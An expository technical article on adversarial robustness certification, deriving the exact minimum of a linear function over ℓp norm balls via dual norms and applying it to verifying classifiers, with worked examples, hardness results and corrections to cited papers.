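# Exact inner maximisation over norm balls in adversarial robustness certification

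## What a robustness certificate has to prove

Adversarial robustness certification is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that no small change to an input can change a classifier's prediction. It exists because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to a person and differ only slightly from data that a neural network classifies correctly, but that the network misclassifies. Testing finds such inputs one at a time, but a certificate has to cover every allowed change, and there are infinitely many, so it requires a mathematical proof. The central problem is to find the change within a given distance that does the most damage. For a linear function, an exact formula gives the answer. Neural networks are not linear, so certification methods have to find ways to make the formula useful for them.

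### The margin and the perturbation set

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image, computes K scores f_1(x), ..., f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. Write y for the correct class. The margin against a rival class i is the difference

m_i(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x).

The prediction is correct if all K − 1 margins are positive. A margin of zero or below means that another class scores at least as high as the correct one.

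The adversary may replace the original input x₀ with any point in a perturbation set C. This set is usually a norm ball, which contains all points x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. The norm measures the size of the change, and the radius ε limits it. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), notes that any ℓp norm can be used. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, the size of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate. Each coordinate, such as a pixel value, can then move up or down by up to ε independently of the others, so the ball is a box. Under the ℓ1 norm, the size is the sum of the absolute changes, and under the ℓ2 norm it is the Euclidean length of the change. Whoever poses the problem chooses ε, and a certificate for one radius does not extend to larger ones.

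The prediction is robust if every margin stays positive over the whole of C. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write this as a single condition on the smallest of the margins, but one can equally take the rivals one by one and show for each i that

min over x in C of m_i(x) > 0.

A ten-class problem gives nine such inequalities. Subtracting two scores is linear, so a verifier (the software that looks for the proof) can merge the subtraction into the last layer of weights and treat the margin as the output of a slightly altered network. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) sets the problem up this way. For a fixed rival class, we can drop the index and write the margin as m(x), a network with one output.

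Papers differ on the sign of the adversary's objective. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) has the adversary maximise the loss, which training tries to minimise. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) maximises the violation of the property and counts the property as proved when the maximum is below zero. From here on, the adversary minimises the margin m, and the certificate is a lower bound on that minimum. If the loss is −m, maximising the loss and minimising the margin give the same worst input, and negating an upper bound on the loss gives a lower bound on the margin.

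Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which equals log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)), where the sum runs over the rival classes. This loss rises when any margin falls. With two classes, the input that maximises the loss is again the one that minimises the margin. With more classes, the input that maximises the loss need not minimise a given margin, and the individual margins determine whether the label flips.

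The word "outer" also has different meanings in training and certification. In the training formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the adversary solves the inner problem, and the outer problem is to choose the network's weights. In certification, the weights are fixed, and the outer variables are parameters of the bound, which the verifier can set freely.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack searches for a bad point in C. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere in the ball, takes a step that lowers the margin, moves back to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. The margin m(x′) at the final point x′ is an upper bound on the true minimum. If m(x′) is zero or negative, x′ is a counterexample that disproves robustness. If m(x′) is positive, x′ is harmless, but infinitely many other points in C remain unchecked.

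A long run of failed attacks does not prove that a network is robust, because the attacks may have missed bad points that exist. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, attacked five published defences again, partly with a method that estimates slopes from random finite steps and so does not need usable gradients. One defence with a reported 75% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell to 0%. Another, at 75% on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, fell below 10%. Four of the five ended under 10%; the exception was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which fits the network to attacked inputs. The defences had mostly made bad points hard to find, without removing them. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most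 papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

Restarting the attack many times gives better evidence about the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods won't find a much higher loss, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out an isolated point with higher loss that gradients never lead to.

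Zhou and colleagues built networks that contain such points. They picked a random perturbation inside the allowed box and trained the network to misclassify it, but only by a small margin, because a large one made the point easier for attacks to find. They also trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else. After they discarded every case where a stronger attack succeeded, 206 counterexamples across 26 networks remained. The usual attacks fail on these inputs even though the predictions are not robust.

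A certificate works from the other side. It is a number b together with a proof that b ≤ m(x) for every x in C. Putting the two together:

b ≤ min over x in C of m(x) ≤ m(x′).

A positive lower bound b proves robustness, but a negative b is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. When b is negative and m(x′) is positive, robustness remains undecided, and this case is very common in verification.

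### Sound, complete and hard

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some allowed perturbation can change. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either certifies the prediction or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Completeness takes more computation, and many useful verifiers do without it. The method of Dvijotham and colleagues is sound but incomplete, so it can fail to prove a true property.

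The field's annual competition penalises wrong answers but not failures to answer. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one false certificate cancels the points from fifteen correct results.

The most common nonlinear part of a network, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), illustrates why completeness takes so much computation. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and outputs max(0, z). The graph of this function is flat to the left of zero and has slope 1 to the right. Pre-activation bounds l ≤ z ≤ u give an interval that contains every value z takes as x ranges over C. If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases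 it is linear over the whole perturbation set and does not add to the difficulty. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning it may be on for some perturbations and off for others.

Take a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1, which is a ball of radius 1 around 0, and the margin

m(x) = ½ + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = ½ + |x|.

Both neurons receive values from −1 to 1, so both are unstable. The graph of the margin is a V with its lowest point at x = 0, where m = ½, so the prediction is robust. Nobody can draw this graph for a thousand neurons, but a program can fix each unstable neuron as on or off, which makes the network linear, and solve every combination. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, note that n ReLUs can force up to 2^n such cases. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90.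 Their solver finished only because, in practice, it could ignore many of the neurons.

The bad worst case comes from the problem itself rather than from any one algorithm. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

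*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) turns a logical formula of k clauses, each joining three true-or-false statements by "or", into a one-layer network with four ReLUs per clause. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, so the inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the midpoint. The largest output over this ball is exactly (k − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of true and false leaves unsatisfied. Deciding whether the output can reach k/3 is therefore the same as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, a standard NP-hard problem.

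Settling for an approximate answer does not make the problem tractable in general. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is already NP-hard. They also show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long logical satisfiability problems take to solve, no algorithm is essentially faster in the worst case than listing all the network's linear pieces. The time this takes grows exponentially with the input dimension, which for an image is the number of pixel values.

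Soltanalian shows, under a standard complexity assumption, that exact maximisation remains hard even when a fixed amount of random noise is added to every weight. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on finely balanced weights. He states that the result concerns worst-case networks and does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Verifiers can still do well in practice, but none can be guaranteed to be both exact and fast on every network.

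### The cost of a search inside a search

The usual compromise is to replace the margin by something simpler that lies below it. Suppose a verifier has a whole family of functions L(x, α), with L(x, α) ≤ m(x) for every x in C whatever the value of the parameters α. Each α then gives a valid certificate, the minimum of L(x, α) over C, and the best certificate in the family is

max over α of min over x in C of L(x, α).

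(Xu and colleagues print a minimum over α at the corresponding place in their paper; the tightest lower bound needs the maximum.)

If L is a complicated function of x, this is a search inside a search. If the outer loop tries 200 settings of α and the inner loop takes 100 steps for each, one margin takes 20,000 steps, and the nine margins of one image in a ten-class problem take 180,000.

The inner minimisation's accuracy matters more than its computing time. If it stops early, it returns a number above the true minimum of L, which is not a lower bound. The certificate is then invalid, and nothing in the output shows this. Because the outer loop looks for large values, it also tends to select the settings of α where the inner search overestimates the minimum most.

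The inner problem has to be solved completely every time, but the outer search can stop early. Every α gives a valid bound, so stopping early only makes the bound somewhat looser. Dvijotham and colleagues call their method "anytime" because one can interrupt it at any moment and keep a valid bound.

A verifier can avoid this problem by making L linear in x. It can build such a function by passing linear bounds backwards through the network layer by layer (bound propagation). The minimum of a linear function over a norm ball has a closed formula in terms of the dual norm, so the verifier does not need an inner search that might not finish. It only has to tune α, which Xu and colleagues do with gradient steps on a graphics processor. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition, combines this kind of tuned bound with branch and bound, which splits hard problems into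 cases.

The formula gives the exact minimum of L, but not necessarily that of the network's margin. In the toy example, every line ½ + s·x with a slope s between −1 and 1 lies below the V of the margin, and s corresponds to α. The line's minimum over the interval from −1 to 1 is exactly ½ − |s|, which requires no search. At s = 1 this gives −½ and no certificate, although the prediction is robust. At s = ¼ it gives ¼, which is enough to certify but only half of the true minimum. At s = 0 it gives ½, so the bound is tight. The inner solution is exact in all three cases, and only the gap between the line's minimum and the margin's changes. Tuning s closes that gap completely here, but tuning cannot do so for every network, since a fast procedure that always closed it would solve an NP-hard problem.

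## The exact minimum of a linear function over a norm ball

The toy example ended with the line ½ + s·x, whose lowest value on the interval from −1 to 1 is ½ − |s|. With many input coordinates, a vector of weights w replaces the slope s, and a norm of w replaces |s|. Write wᵀx for the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Then

min over ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε of (wᵀx + b) = wᵀx₀ + b − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For finite p, the norm ‖v‖_p is (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p), and ‖v‖_∞ is the largest |v_i|. The term wᵀx₀ + b is the value at the centre of the ball, and ε‖w‖_q is the most the adversary can subtract from it. The condition on p and q pairs ℓ∞ with ℓ1, and ℓ2 with itself. Computing the right-hand side for these three norms takes one pass over the weights.

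### Why the formula holds

Every point of the ball has the form x₀ + δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, and

wᵀ(x₀ + δ) + b = (wᵀx₀ + b) + wᵀδ.

The adversary controls only wᵀδ. The largest value that this product can reach on a ball of radius 1 is the dual norm of w, which Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, define for any norm as

‖w‖* = max over ‖z‖ ≤ 1 of wᵀz.

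A ball of radius ε is the unit ball scaled by ε, so the maximum of wᵀδ is ε‖w‖*. The ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, so the minimum is −ε‖w‖*. Both results follow from the definition of the dual norm and hold for every norm. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm. Proving this requires showing that no perturbation in the ball lowers the function by more than ε‖w‖_q and that some perturbation lowers it by exactly that much.

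Hölder's inequality, |wᵀδ| ≤ ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p, supplies the limit. For p = ∞ it takes one line. Each |δ_i| is at most ε, so |wᵀδ| ≤ Σ|w_i||δ_i| ≤ ε Σ|w_i|. For p = 1, replace each |w_i| in the same sum by the largest one. For values of p in between, start from Young's inequality, uv ≤ u^p/p + v^q/q for non-negative numbers u and v, which follows from the convexity of the exponential function. Divide δ by ‖δ‖_p and w by ‖w‖_q, so that both vectors have norm 1. Applying Young's inequality to each pair |δ_i|, |w_i| and adding up gives

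Σ|w_i||δ_i| ≤ 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and multiplying the two norms back in gives Hölder's inequality. (If either vector is zero, both sides are zero.)

To show that the adversary can reach this limit, take 1 < p < ∞, w ≠ 0 and the perturbation

δ_i = −ε · sign(w_i) · |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1).

Since (q − 1)p = q, the p-th powers of the absolute values of this perturbation's entries add up to ε^p, so the perturbation lies on the surface of the ball. Its product with w is −ε Σ|w_i|^q / ‖w‖_q^(q−1) = −ε‖w‖_q. The formula therefore gives the exact minimum, which the function attains at x₀ plus this perturbation. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the maximum, wᵀx₀ + b + ε‖w‖_q.

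### The worst perturbation in each norm

For p = ∞, the exponent q − 1 is zero and the worst perturbation is −ε·sign(w), so every coordinate moves by the full ε against the sign of its weight, however small the weight. For p = 2, the worst perturbation is −ε·w/‖w‖₂, a step of length ε in the direction opposite to w, so each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight.

For p = 1, the absolute changes to the coordinates can sum to at most ε. Each unit of change in coordinate i can lower the function by |w_i|, so the adversary does best by putting the whole change on a coordinate with the largest |w_i|. As p falls from ∞ towards 1, the exponent q − 1 rises from zero without limit, and the perturbation concentrates increasingly on the coordinates with large weights.

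For 1 < p < ∞ and w ≠ 0, the minimiser is unique because the ball has no flat faces. The ℓ∞ ball has flat faces, so if a weight is zero, the perturbation in that coordinate can take any value in [−ε, ε] without changing the result. Under ℓ1, if several coordinates tie for the largest |w_i|, the adversary can split the budget between them in any proportion. For example, with w = (2, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1, the perturbations (−0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.05, 0.05, 0) both lower the function by 0.2. If w is zero, every point of the ball is a minimiser.

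All tied points give the same minimum, so ties do not affect the certificate. They do affect a verifier that differentiates the bound with respect to w, because the dual norm is not differentiable exactly where the minimiser is not unique.

The table uses a linear margin with w = (3, −1, 0.5), a value of 0.4 at x₀, and ε = 0.1. Its last column gives the exact robust radius, 0.4/‖w‖_q, the value of ε at which the smallest margin reaches zero.

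| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Smallest margin | Exact robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4.5 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.05 | 0.089 |
| ℓ3 | 3.501 | (−0.093, 0.053, −0.038) | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| ℓ2 | 3.202 | (−0.094, 0.031, −0.016) | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.133 |

At ε = 0.1 the prediction is robust under three of the norms but not under ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, perturbing the first coordinate reduces the margin by 0.3, the same as under ℓ1, and perturbing the two coordinates with smaller weights reduces it by another 0.15, which makes it negative.

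### Why equal radii are not equal threats

At the same ε, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. The difference is modest with three coordinates but grows with the number of coordinates n. If all the weights have magnitude m, the adversary can lower the function by at most εmn under ℓ∞, εm√n under ℓ2 and εm under ℓ1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the ℓ∞ case to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the n weights have average magnitude m, ‖w‖₁ is mn, so a perturbation that is invisible in any one pixel can shift the output in proportion to the number of pixels. They argued that a linear model with enough inputs is therefore vulnerable too, whereas earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

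An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the margin falls by 0.784 under ℓ∞, by 0.028 under ℓ2 and by 0.001 under ℓ1. To match the ℓ∞ adversary, an ℓ2 adversary would need a radius of 2.8 and an ℓ1 adversary a radius of 78.4. These ratios are the largest possible for this number of pixels. If w has a single non-zero entry, all three adversaries reduce the margin equally, and weights in practice fall between these two cases.

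Random noise is much weaker than the worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the expected dot product of any fixed vector with zero-mean noise is zero. In the MNIST example, randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at each pixel typically raises or lowers the margin by about εm√n = 0.028, which is 1/28 of the change from the worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation with the same ε. A classifier can therefore tolerate heavy random noise and still have a tiny robust radius.

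For a given radius ε, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so a certificate for the ℓ∞ ball also covers the other two. Certificates carry over in the other direction only at a smaller radius. On 784 pixels, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 1/28, or about 0.036, so a robust radius means little unless its norm is stated.

Mathematics does not determine which norm to use. Goodfellow and colleagues justify ℓ∞ by the limited precision of the data. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. This argument supports a very small ε, but not obviously the larger values that papers commonly test.

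### Stretched and tilted balls

Input coordinates often have different units or different precision. The box in which coordinate i may move by up to ε_i is the ℓ∞ version of a more general set, which consists of all points x₀ + ε ⊙ z with ‖z‖_p ≤ 1. Here ε is a vector of radii and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Since wᵀ(ε ⊙ z) = (ε ⊙ w)ᵀz, the radii can move over to the weights, and the minimum is

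wᵀx₀ + b − ‖ε ⊙ w‖_q.

For a box the last term is Σ ε_i|w_i|. With the weights from the table and radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the loss is 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.35, and the margin stays positive at 0.05. The average radius is larger than the 0.1 that changed the prediction before, but the coordinate with the large weight now has a smaller radius.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) use this version of the formula in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* to bound the states that a system such as a quadrotor can reach when a neural network steers it. They had first solved the linear problem with a general-purpose solver for linear programs (optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints). The closed formula gave the same bounds about ten times faster. Their lemma is stated for finite p, but the proof also covers p = ∞, which they give as the example.

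A verifier also produces boxes with uneven sides when it cuts the original box into smaller pieces. A side that runs from l_i to u_i has centre (l_i + u_i)/2 and radius (u_i − l_i)/2. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, prove the box formula under the name "dual norm concretization" and use it in the α,β-CROWN verifier. Concretisation turns a linear bound into a number.

A tilted ellipsoid, whose axes do not line up with the coordinate axes, is the set of points x₀ + Az with ‖z‖₂ ≤ 1 for some matrix A. The same substitution gives a loss of ‖Aᵀw‖₂, or √(wᵀQw) with Q = AAᵀ, and the worst perturbation is −Qw/√(wᵀQw) whenever the loss is not zero. If z ranges over the unit ℓp ball instead, the loss is ‖Aᵀw‖_q.

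The off-diagonal entries of Q describe how coordinates tend to move together. Suppose each diagonal entry of Q is 0.01 and the entries that link the first two coordinates are 0.008. Every coordinate can still move by at most 0.1. The first two weights, 3 and −1, have opposite signs, so joint movements partly cancel. The loss is √0.0545 ≈ 0.233 and the smallest margin is 0.167, compared with 0.080 for the round ball. If those entries are −0.008 instead, the two coordinates tend to move in opposite directions, and the margin drops to 0.012.

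Practitioners often rescale input features to roughly equal variance before training. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor note that, in terms of robustness, this amounts to assuming that the noise fills an ellipsoid in the original units.

### Exact certificates for linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes each score as f_i(x) = w_iᵀx + b_i. Its margin against a rival i is (w_y − w_i)ᵀx + b_y − b_i, which is again linear, so the formula gives the exact minimum. The prediction is robust if and only if

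m_i(x₀) > ε‖w_y − w_i‖_q for every rival i.

The exact robust radius is the smallest of the ratios m_i(x₀)/‖w_y − w_i‖_q. No smaller perturbation changes the prediction, and at this radius the minimiser produces a tie. A program that computes these ratios is sound and complete, and for ten classes it needs to compute only nine norms. The hardness results for ReLU networks do not apply because a linear classifier has no unstable neurons.

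The rival class that determines the radius need not be the one with the second-highest score. Under ℓ∞, a rival with a margin of 0.4 and ‖w_y − w_i‖₁ = 4.5 ties with class y at a radius of 0.4/4.5 ≈ 0.089. A higher-scoring rival, with a margin of 0.2 and ‖w_y − w_i‖₁ = 1, ties with class y at a radius of 0.2.

Subtracting the two classes' weights before taking the norm keeps the result exact. Suppose that the correct class has weights (5, 2, 1) and the rival has (2, 3, 0.5). The difference is (3, −1, 0.5), and at ε = 0.1 the margin can fall by at most 0.45. Bounding the two scores separately would let the correct score fall by 0.8 and the rival's rise by 0.55, a total of 1.35. But the correct score is lowest when all three coordinates move down, and the rival's is highest when all three move up, so no single input achieves both. The separate bound is still sound, but it overstates the worst-case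 fall by a factor of three. Goodfellow and colleagues raise the same objection to penalising the ℓ1 norm of each class's weights as a defence, since this treats the scores as if an adversary could perturb them independently.

For a linear classifier, the same formula gives the best attack and the certificate. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model (a linear classifier for two classes) to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unperturbed images and 99% of the images perturbed by −ε·sign(w), or by +ε·sign(w) for the other class, at ε = 0.25. Because this attack is optimal, 99% is the worst-case error over the whole ball, including points with pixel values outside the valid range. The verified accuracy at this radius is therefore 1%, the highest any verifier could prove.

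The first layer of a neural network is also linear in the input, so the formula gives exact pre-activation bounds for each of its neurons. In *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, these bounds take the form

l = Wx₀ + b − ε‖W‖_q and u = Wx₀ + b + ε‖W‖_q,

where W is the first layer's weight matrix and ‖W‖_q is the column of the norms of its rows. Each bound is exact for its own neuron. Different neurons usually reach their limits at different inputs, however, so the bounds together allow combinations of values that no input in the ball produces.

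### Where the formula came from

The mathematics is much older than adversarial examples. It entered machine learning through robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under the worst data in a given uncertainty set. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor credit late-1990s papers by El Ghaoui and Lebret and by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski with showing that, for several problems, protecting against bounded disturbances is equivalent to regularisation, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting. Their own paper extended this result to support vector machines, linear classifiers that minimise the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(wᵀx + b)) for labels y of +1 or −1.

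Suppose an adversary may shift the training points x₁, x₂, … by disturbances δ₁, δ₂, … whose norms add up to at most c. If no linear classifier gets every training point right, then for any w and b, the worst-case training loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖*.

The hinge loss never rises faster than its argument, so shifting point i by δ_i adds at most ‖δ_i‖·‖w‖* to the loss, and all the shifts together add at most c‖w‖*. The adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget on one point that is on the wrong side of the boundary. Such a point exists by assumption, and its loss is already on the sloping part of the hinge, so shifting it in the worst direction raises the loss by c‖w‖*.

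Xu, Caramanis and Mannor used this result to explain why regularised classifiers do well on new data. They did not certify individual predictions. They made the training points share one disturbance budget because they considered it too conservative to give every point its own worst-case disturbance at the same time. Certification doesn't need a shared budget because it concerns one input at a time, and the adversary can choose any disturbance in the ball around that input.

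Goodfellow and colleagues turned the formula into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method. It replaces the training loss with its linear approximation at x₀, whose weights are the gradient, and takes the optimal step for this approximation, +ε times the sign of the gradient. The step uses +ε rather than −ε because this adversary maximises a loss. One step at ε = 0.25 made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images. Goodfellow and colleagues also put the worst case into the training loss of a linear model, which was an early form of training against the formula.

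Similar attacks exist for other norms. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues gave the name Fast Gradient L2 to the version that divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm, which is the optimal step for p = 2. They also proposed dividing by the ℓ∞ norm, which gives a step that stays in the ℓ∞ ball but does not generally reach the worst point there. With weights (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, this step changes the function by 0.342, while the sign step changes it by 0.45.

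For a nonlinear network, the fast gradient sign method minimises the linear approximation of the margin exactly, but this does not prove robustness because the tangent at x₀ can lie above the margin. For example, the margin m(x) = ½ − 3·ReLU(x − ½) on the interval from −1 to 1 has zero slope at x₀ = 0, so its linear approximation is ½ everywhere, although the margin falls to −1 at x = 1.

Dvijotham and colleagues proved that repeating the step finds the exact worst case for one class of networks. The network must have a single hidden layer with a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, and the perturbation set must be a small ℓ2 ball. Each round computes the gradient at the current point and moves to the point in the ball that is optimal for that gradient. If ν is the length of the gradient at x₀ and L bounds how quickly the gradient changes, the method converges to the global optimum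 for every radius ε below ν/(2L). At ε = ν/(4L), the error bound shrinks by a factor of three each round. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong and exclude most practical cases.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) moved from attacks to guarantees in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. For each input, they gave a lower bound on the size of the change an adversary needs to alter the decision, and they described these bounds as the first formal guarantees of this kind. Dvijotham and colleagues say that this work and a 2018 method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang are both based on the ℓ2 formula for linear classifiers.

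Over a ball of radius ε, a smooth margin can fall by at most ε times the largest dual norm of its gradient in the ball. If this largest value replaces ‖w_y − w_i‖_q, the formula for the exact radius gives a lower bound on the true radius. The bound is loose if the gradient is large only in a part of the ball that the strongest attack does not pass through. Hein and Andriushchenko worked with kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer.

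Anyone who implements the formula should be careful with the appendix of Dvijotham and colleagues. It considers the maximum of (Wᵀμ)ᵀx + bᵀμ over the ball ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, where μ is a vector of multipliers, and prints the answer as bᵀμ − ‖Wᵀμ‖*. This leaves out both the value at the centre and the radius, and the minus sign belongs to a minimum. The correct maximum is

(Wᵀμ)ᵀx̂ + bᵀμ + ε‖Wᵀμ‖*.

The error is easy to see when ε is zero, because the ball then contains only x̂ and the answer must be the value there. Code that copied the printed line could report a maximum violation far too low and certify predictions that are not robust. The paper's main text includes both the centre and the radius in its ℓ2 formula for linear classifiers.

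## Perturbation sets other than a plain norm ball

The dual norm solves one case of the problem of minimising a linear function over a set C. Dvijotham and colleagues require only that C be bounded and that an efficient method exist for optimising linear functions over it. C need not be a ball or even convex. In one of their examples, the input specifies which edges of a graph are on, and these edges must form a spanning tree, which connects all the points without a loop. Ten points with an edge between every pair have 100 million spanning trees, yet a standard greedy algorithm quickly finds the one with the lowest total weight. A box cut by one linear constraint also qualifies, which helps verifiers that split a problem into cases. The set of strings of zeros and ones that satisfy a logical formula may not qualify, because finding even one such string can be NP-hard.

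### Why the set need not be convex

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of C is the smallest convex set that contains C, and it consists of all weighted averages of points in C. Take such an average, y = t₁x₁ + … + t_mx_m, where the weights t_j are non-negative and add up to 1. Then

wᵀy = t₁wᵀx₁ + … + t_mwᵀx_m,

and an average of numbers can't be lower than the lowest of them. No point of the hull therefore has a lower value than the best point of C. The hull contains C, so the two minima are equal.

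Pixels in digital images take only certain values, so the allowed perturbations are a discrete subset of the norm ball. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) restricts each input coordinate to multiples of 1/q between 0 and 1. The convex hull of the points inside an ℓ∞ ball is a box, so the box formula still gives the exact minimum. With 8-bit pixels and ε = 0.1, a pixel can move by at most 25 steps of 1/255, or about 0.098, so the hull is slightly smaller than the ball.

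The equality holds for linear functions but not for networks. Suppose the margin is |x| − ½ = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ½ and the adversary can choose only x = −1 or x = 1. The margin is ½ at both points, so the prediction is robust. The pre-activations of both neurons range from −1 to 1, the same bounds as for the whole interval. Any linear lower bound that bound propagation derives from them must also hold at x = 0, where the margin is −½. Its value is therefore −½ or less at one of the two points, and the verifier can't certify the prediction. Checking the two points separately would prove robustness.

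Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, note that linear bound propagation gives the same result over a set C and over its convex hull. A certificate from a single linear bound therefore also covers the hull, so no such certificate exists if the hull contains a counterexample, even if C contains none.

### Norm balls cut by the pixel range

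An ℓ∞ ball around a nearly black pixel contains negative brightness values, which no image has. The adversary can therefore choose only from the intersection of the ball with the pixel range from 0 to 1. For example, take the earlier linear margin, with w = (3, −1, 0.5) and value 0.4, at the input x̂ = (0.05, 0.98, 0.5). Let r_i be the distance that coordinate i can move in the harmful direction (down for a positive weight, up for a negative one) before it reaches the end of the range. Then r = (0.05, 0.02, 0.5).

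For an ℓ∞ ball, the coordinates remain independent, and the adversary moves each by ε or r_i, whichever is smaller. The margin falls by

Σ |w_i| · min(ε, r_i),

which takes one pass over the coordinates. At ε = 0.1 the fall is 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.22, compared with 0.45 for the whole ball. The smallest margin is 0.18 instead of −0.05, so the prediction is robust after all. The formula for an uneven box gives the same result, but the verifier must use the centre of the cut box, (0.075, 0.94, 0.5), and not x̂. The margin at this centre is 0.515, and the radii 0.075, 0.06 and 0.1 lower it by 0.335.

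Under ℓ1, the coordinates share one budget. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the greedy solution. The adversary moves the coordinate with the largest |w_i| until it reaches the end of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. This is optimal because shifting budget from a larger weight to a smaller one can only reduce the fall. With a budget of 0.1, the first coordinate uses 0.05, the second 0.02 and the third the remaining 0.03, for a fall of 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.185. Without the range limits, the fall would be 0.3. Sorting the weights takes O(n log n) steps for n coordinates.

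As printed, Croce and Hein's proposition orders the weights in reverse. Following it literally would put the whole budget on the third coordinate and give a fall of 0.05, about a quarter of the true value, so a verifier that copied it would be unsound.

For ℓ2, the squares of the changes share a budget, and the solution needs a one-dimensional search. Attach a multiplier λ > 0 to the length constraint and minimise

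wᵀδ + (λ/2)(‖δ‖₂² − ε²)

over the pixel range alone. The problem now separates into coordinates, and the best choice moves coordinate i by min(|w_i|/λ, r_i) in its harmful direction. Raising λ shortens the perturbation, so the verifier searches for the λ that makes its length exactly ε. (If the perturbation that moves every useful coordinate by its full r_i already fits in the ball, that perturbation is the answer.) In the example, λ is about 5.93. The first two coordinates stop at the ends of their ranges, the third moves by 0.084, and the fall is 0.212. This minimum is exact, although ℓ2 certificates for deep networks are often loose for other reasons.

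The search over λ can stop early if the verifier reports the minimum of the expression with the multiplier, which is −0.218 at λ = 10. The added term is zero or negative at every point of the ball, so this minimum is a valid lower bound on wᵀδ. It slightly overstates the fall in the margin but can't lead to a false certificate. Reporting the fall caused by the perturbation found at λ = 10 would be unsound, because that perturbation is too short and lowers the margin by only 0.195.

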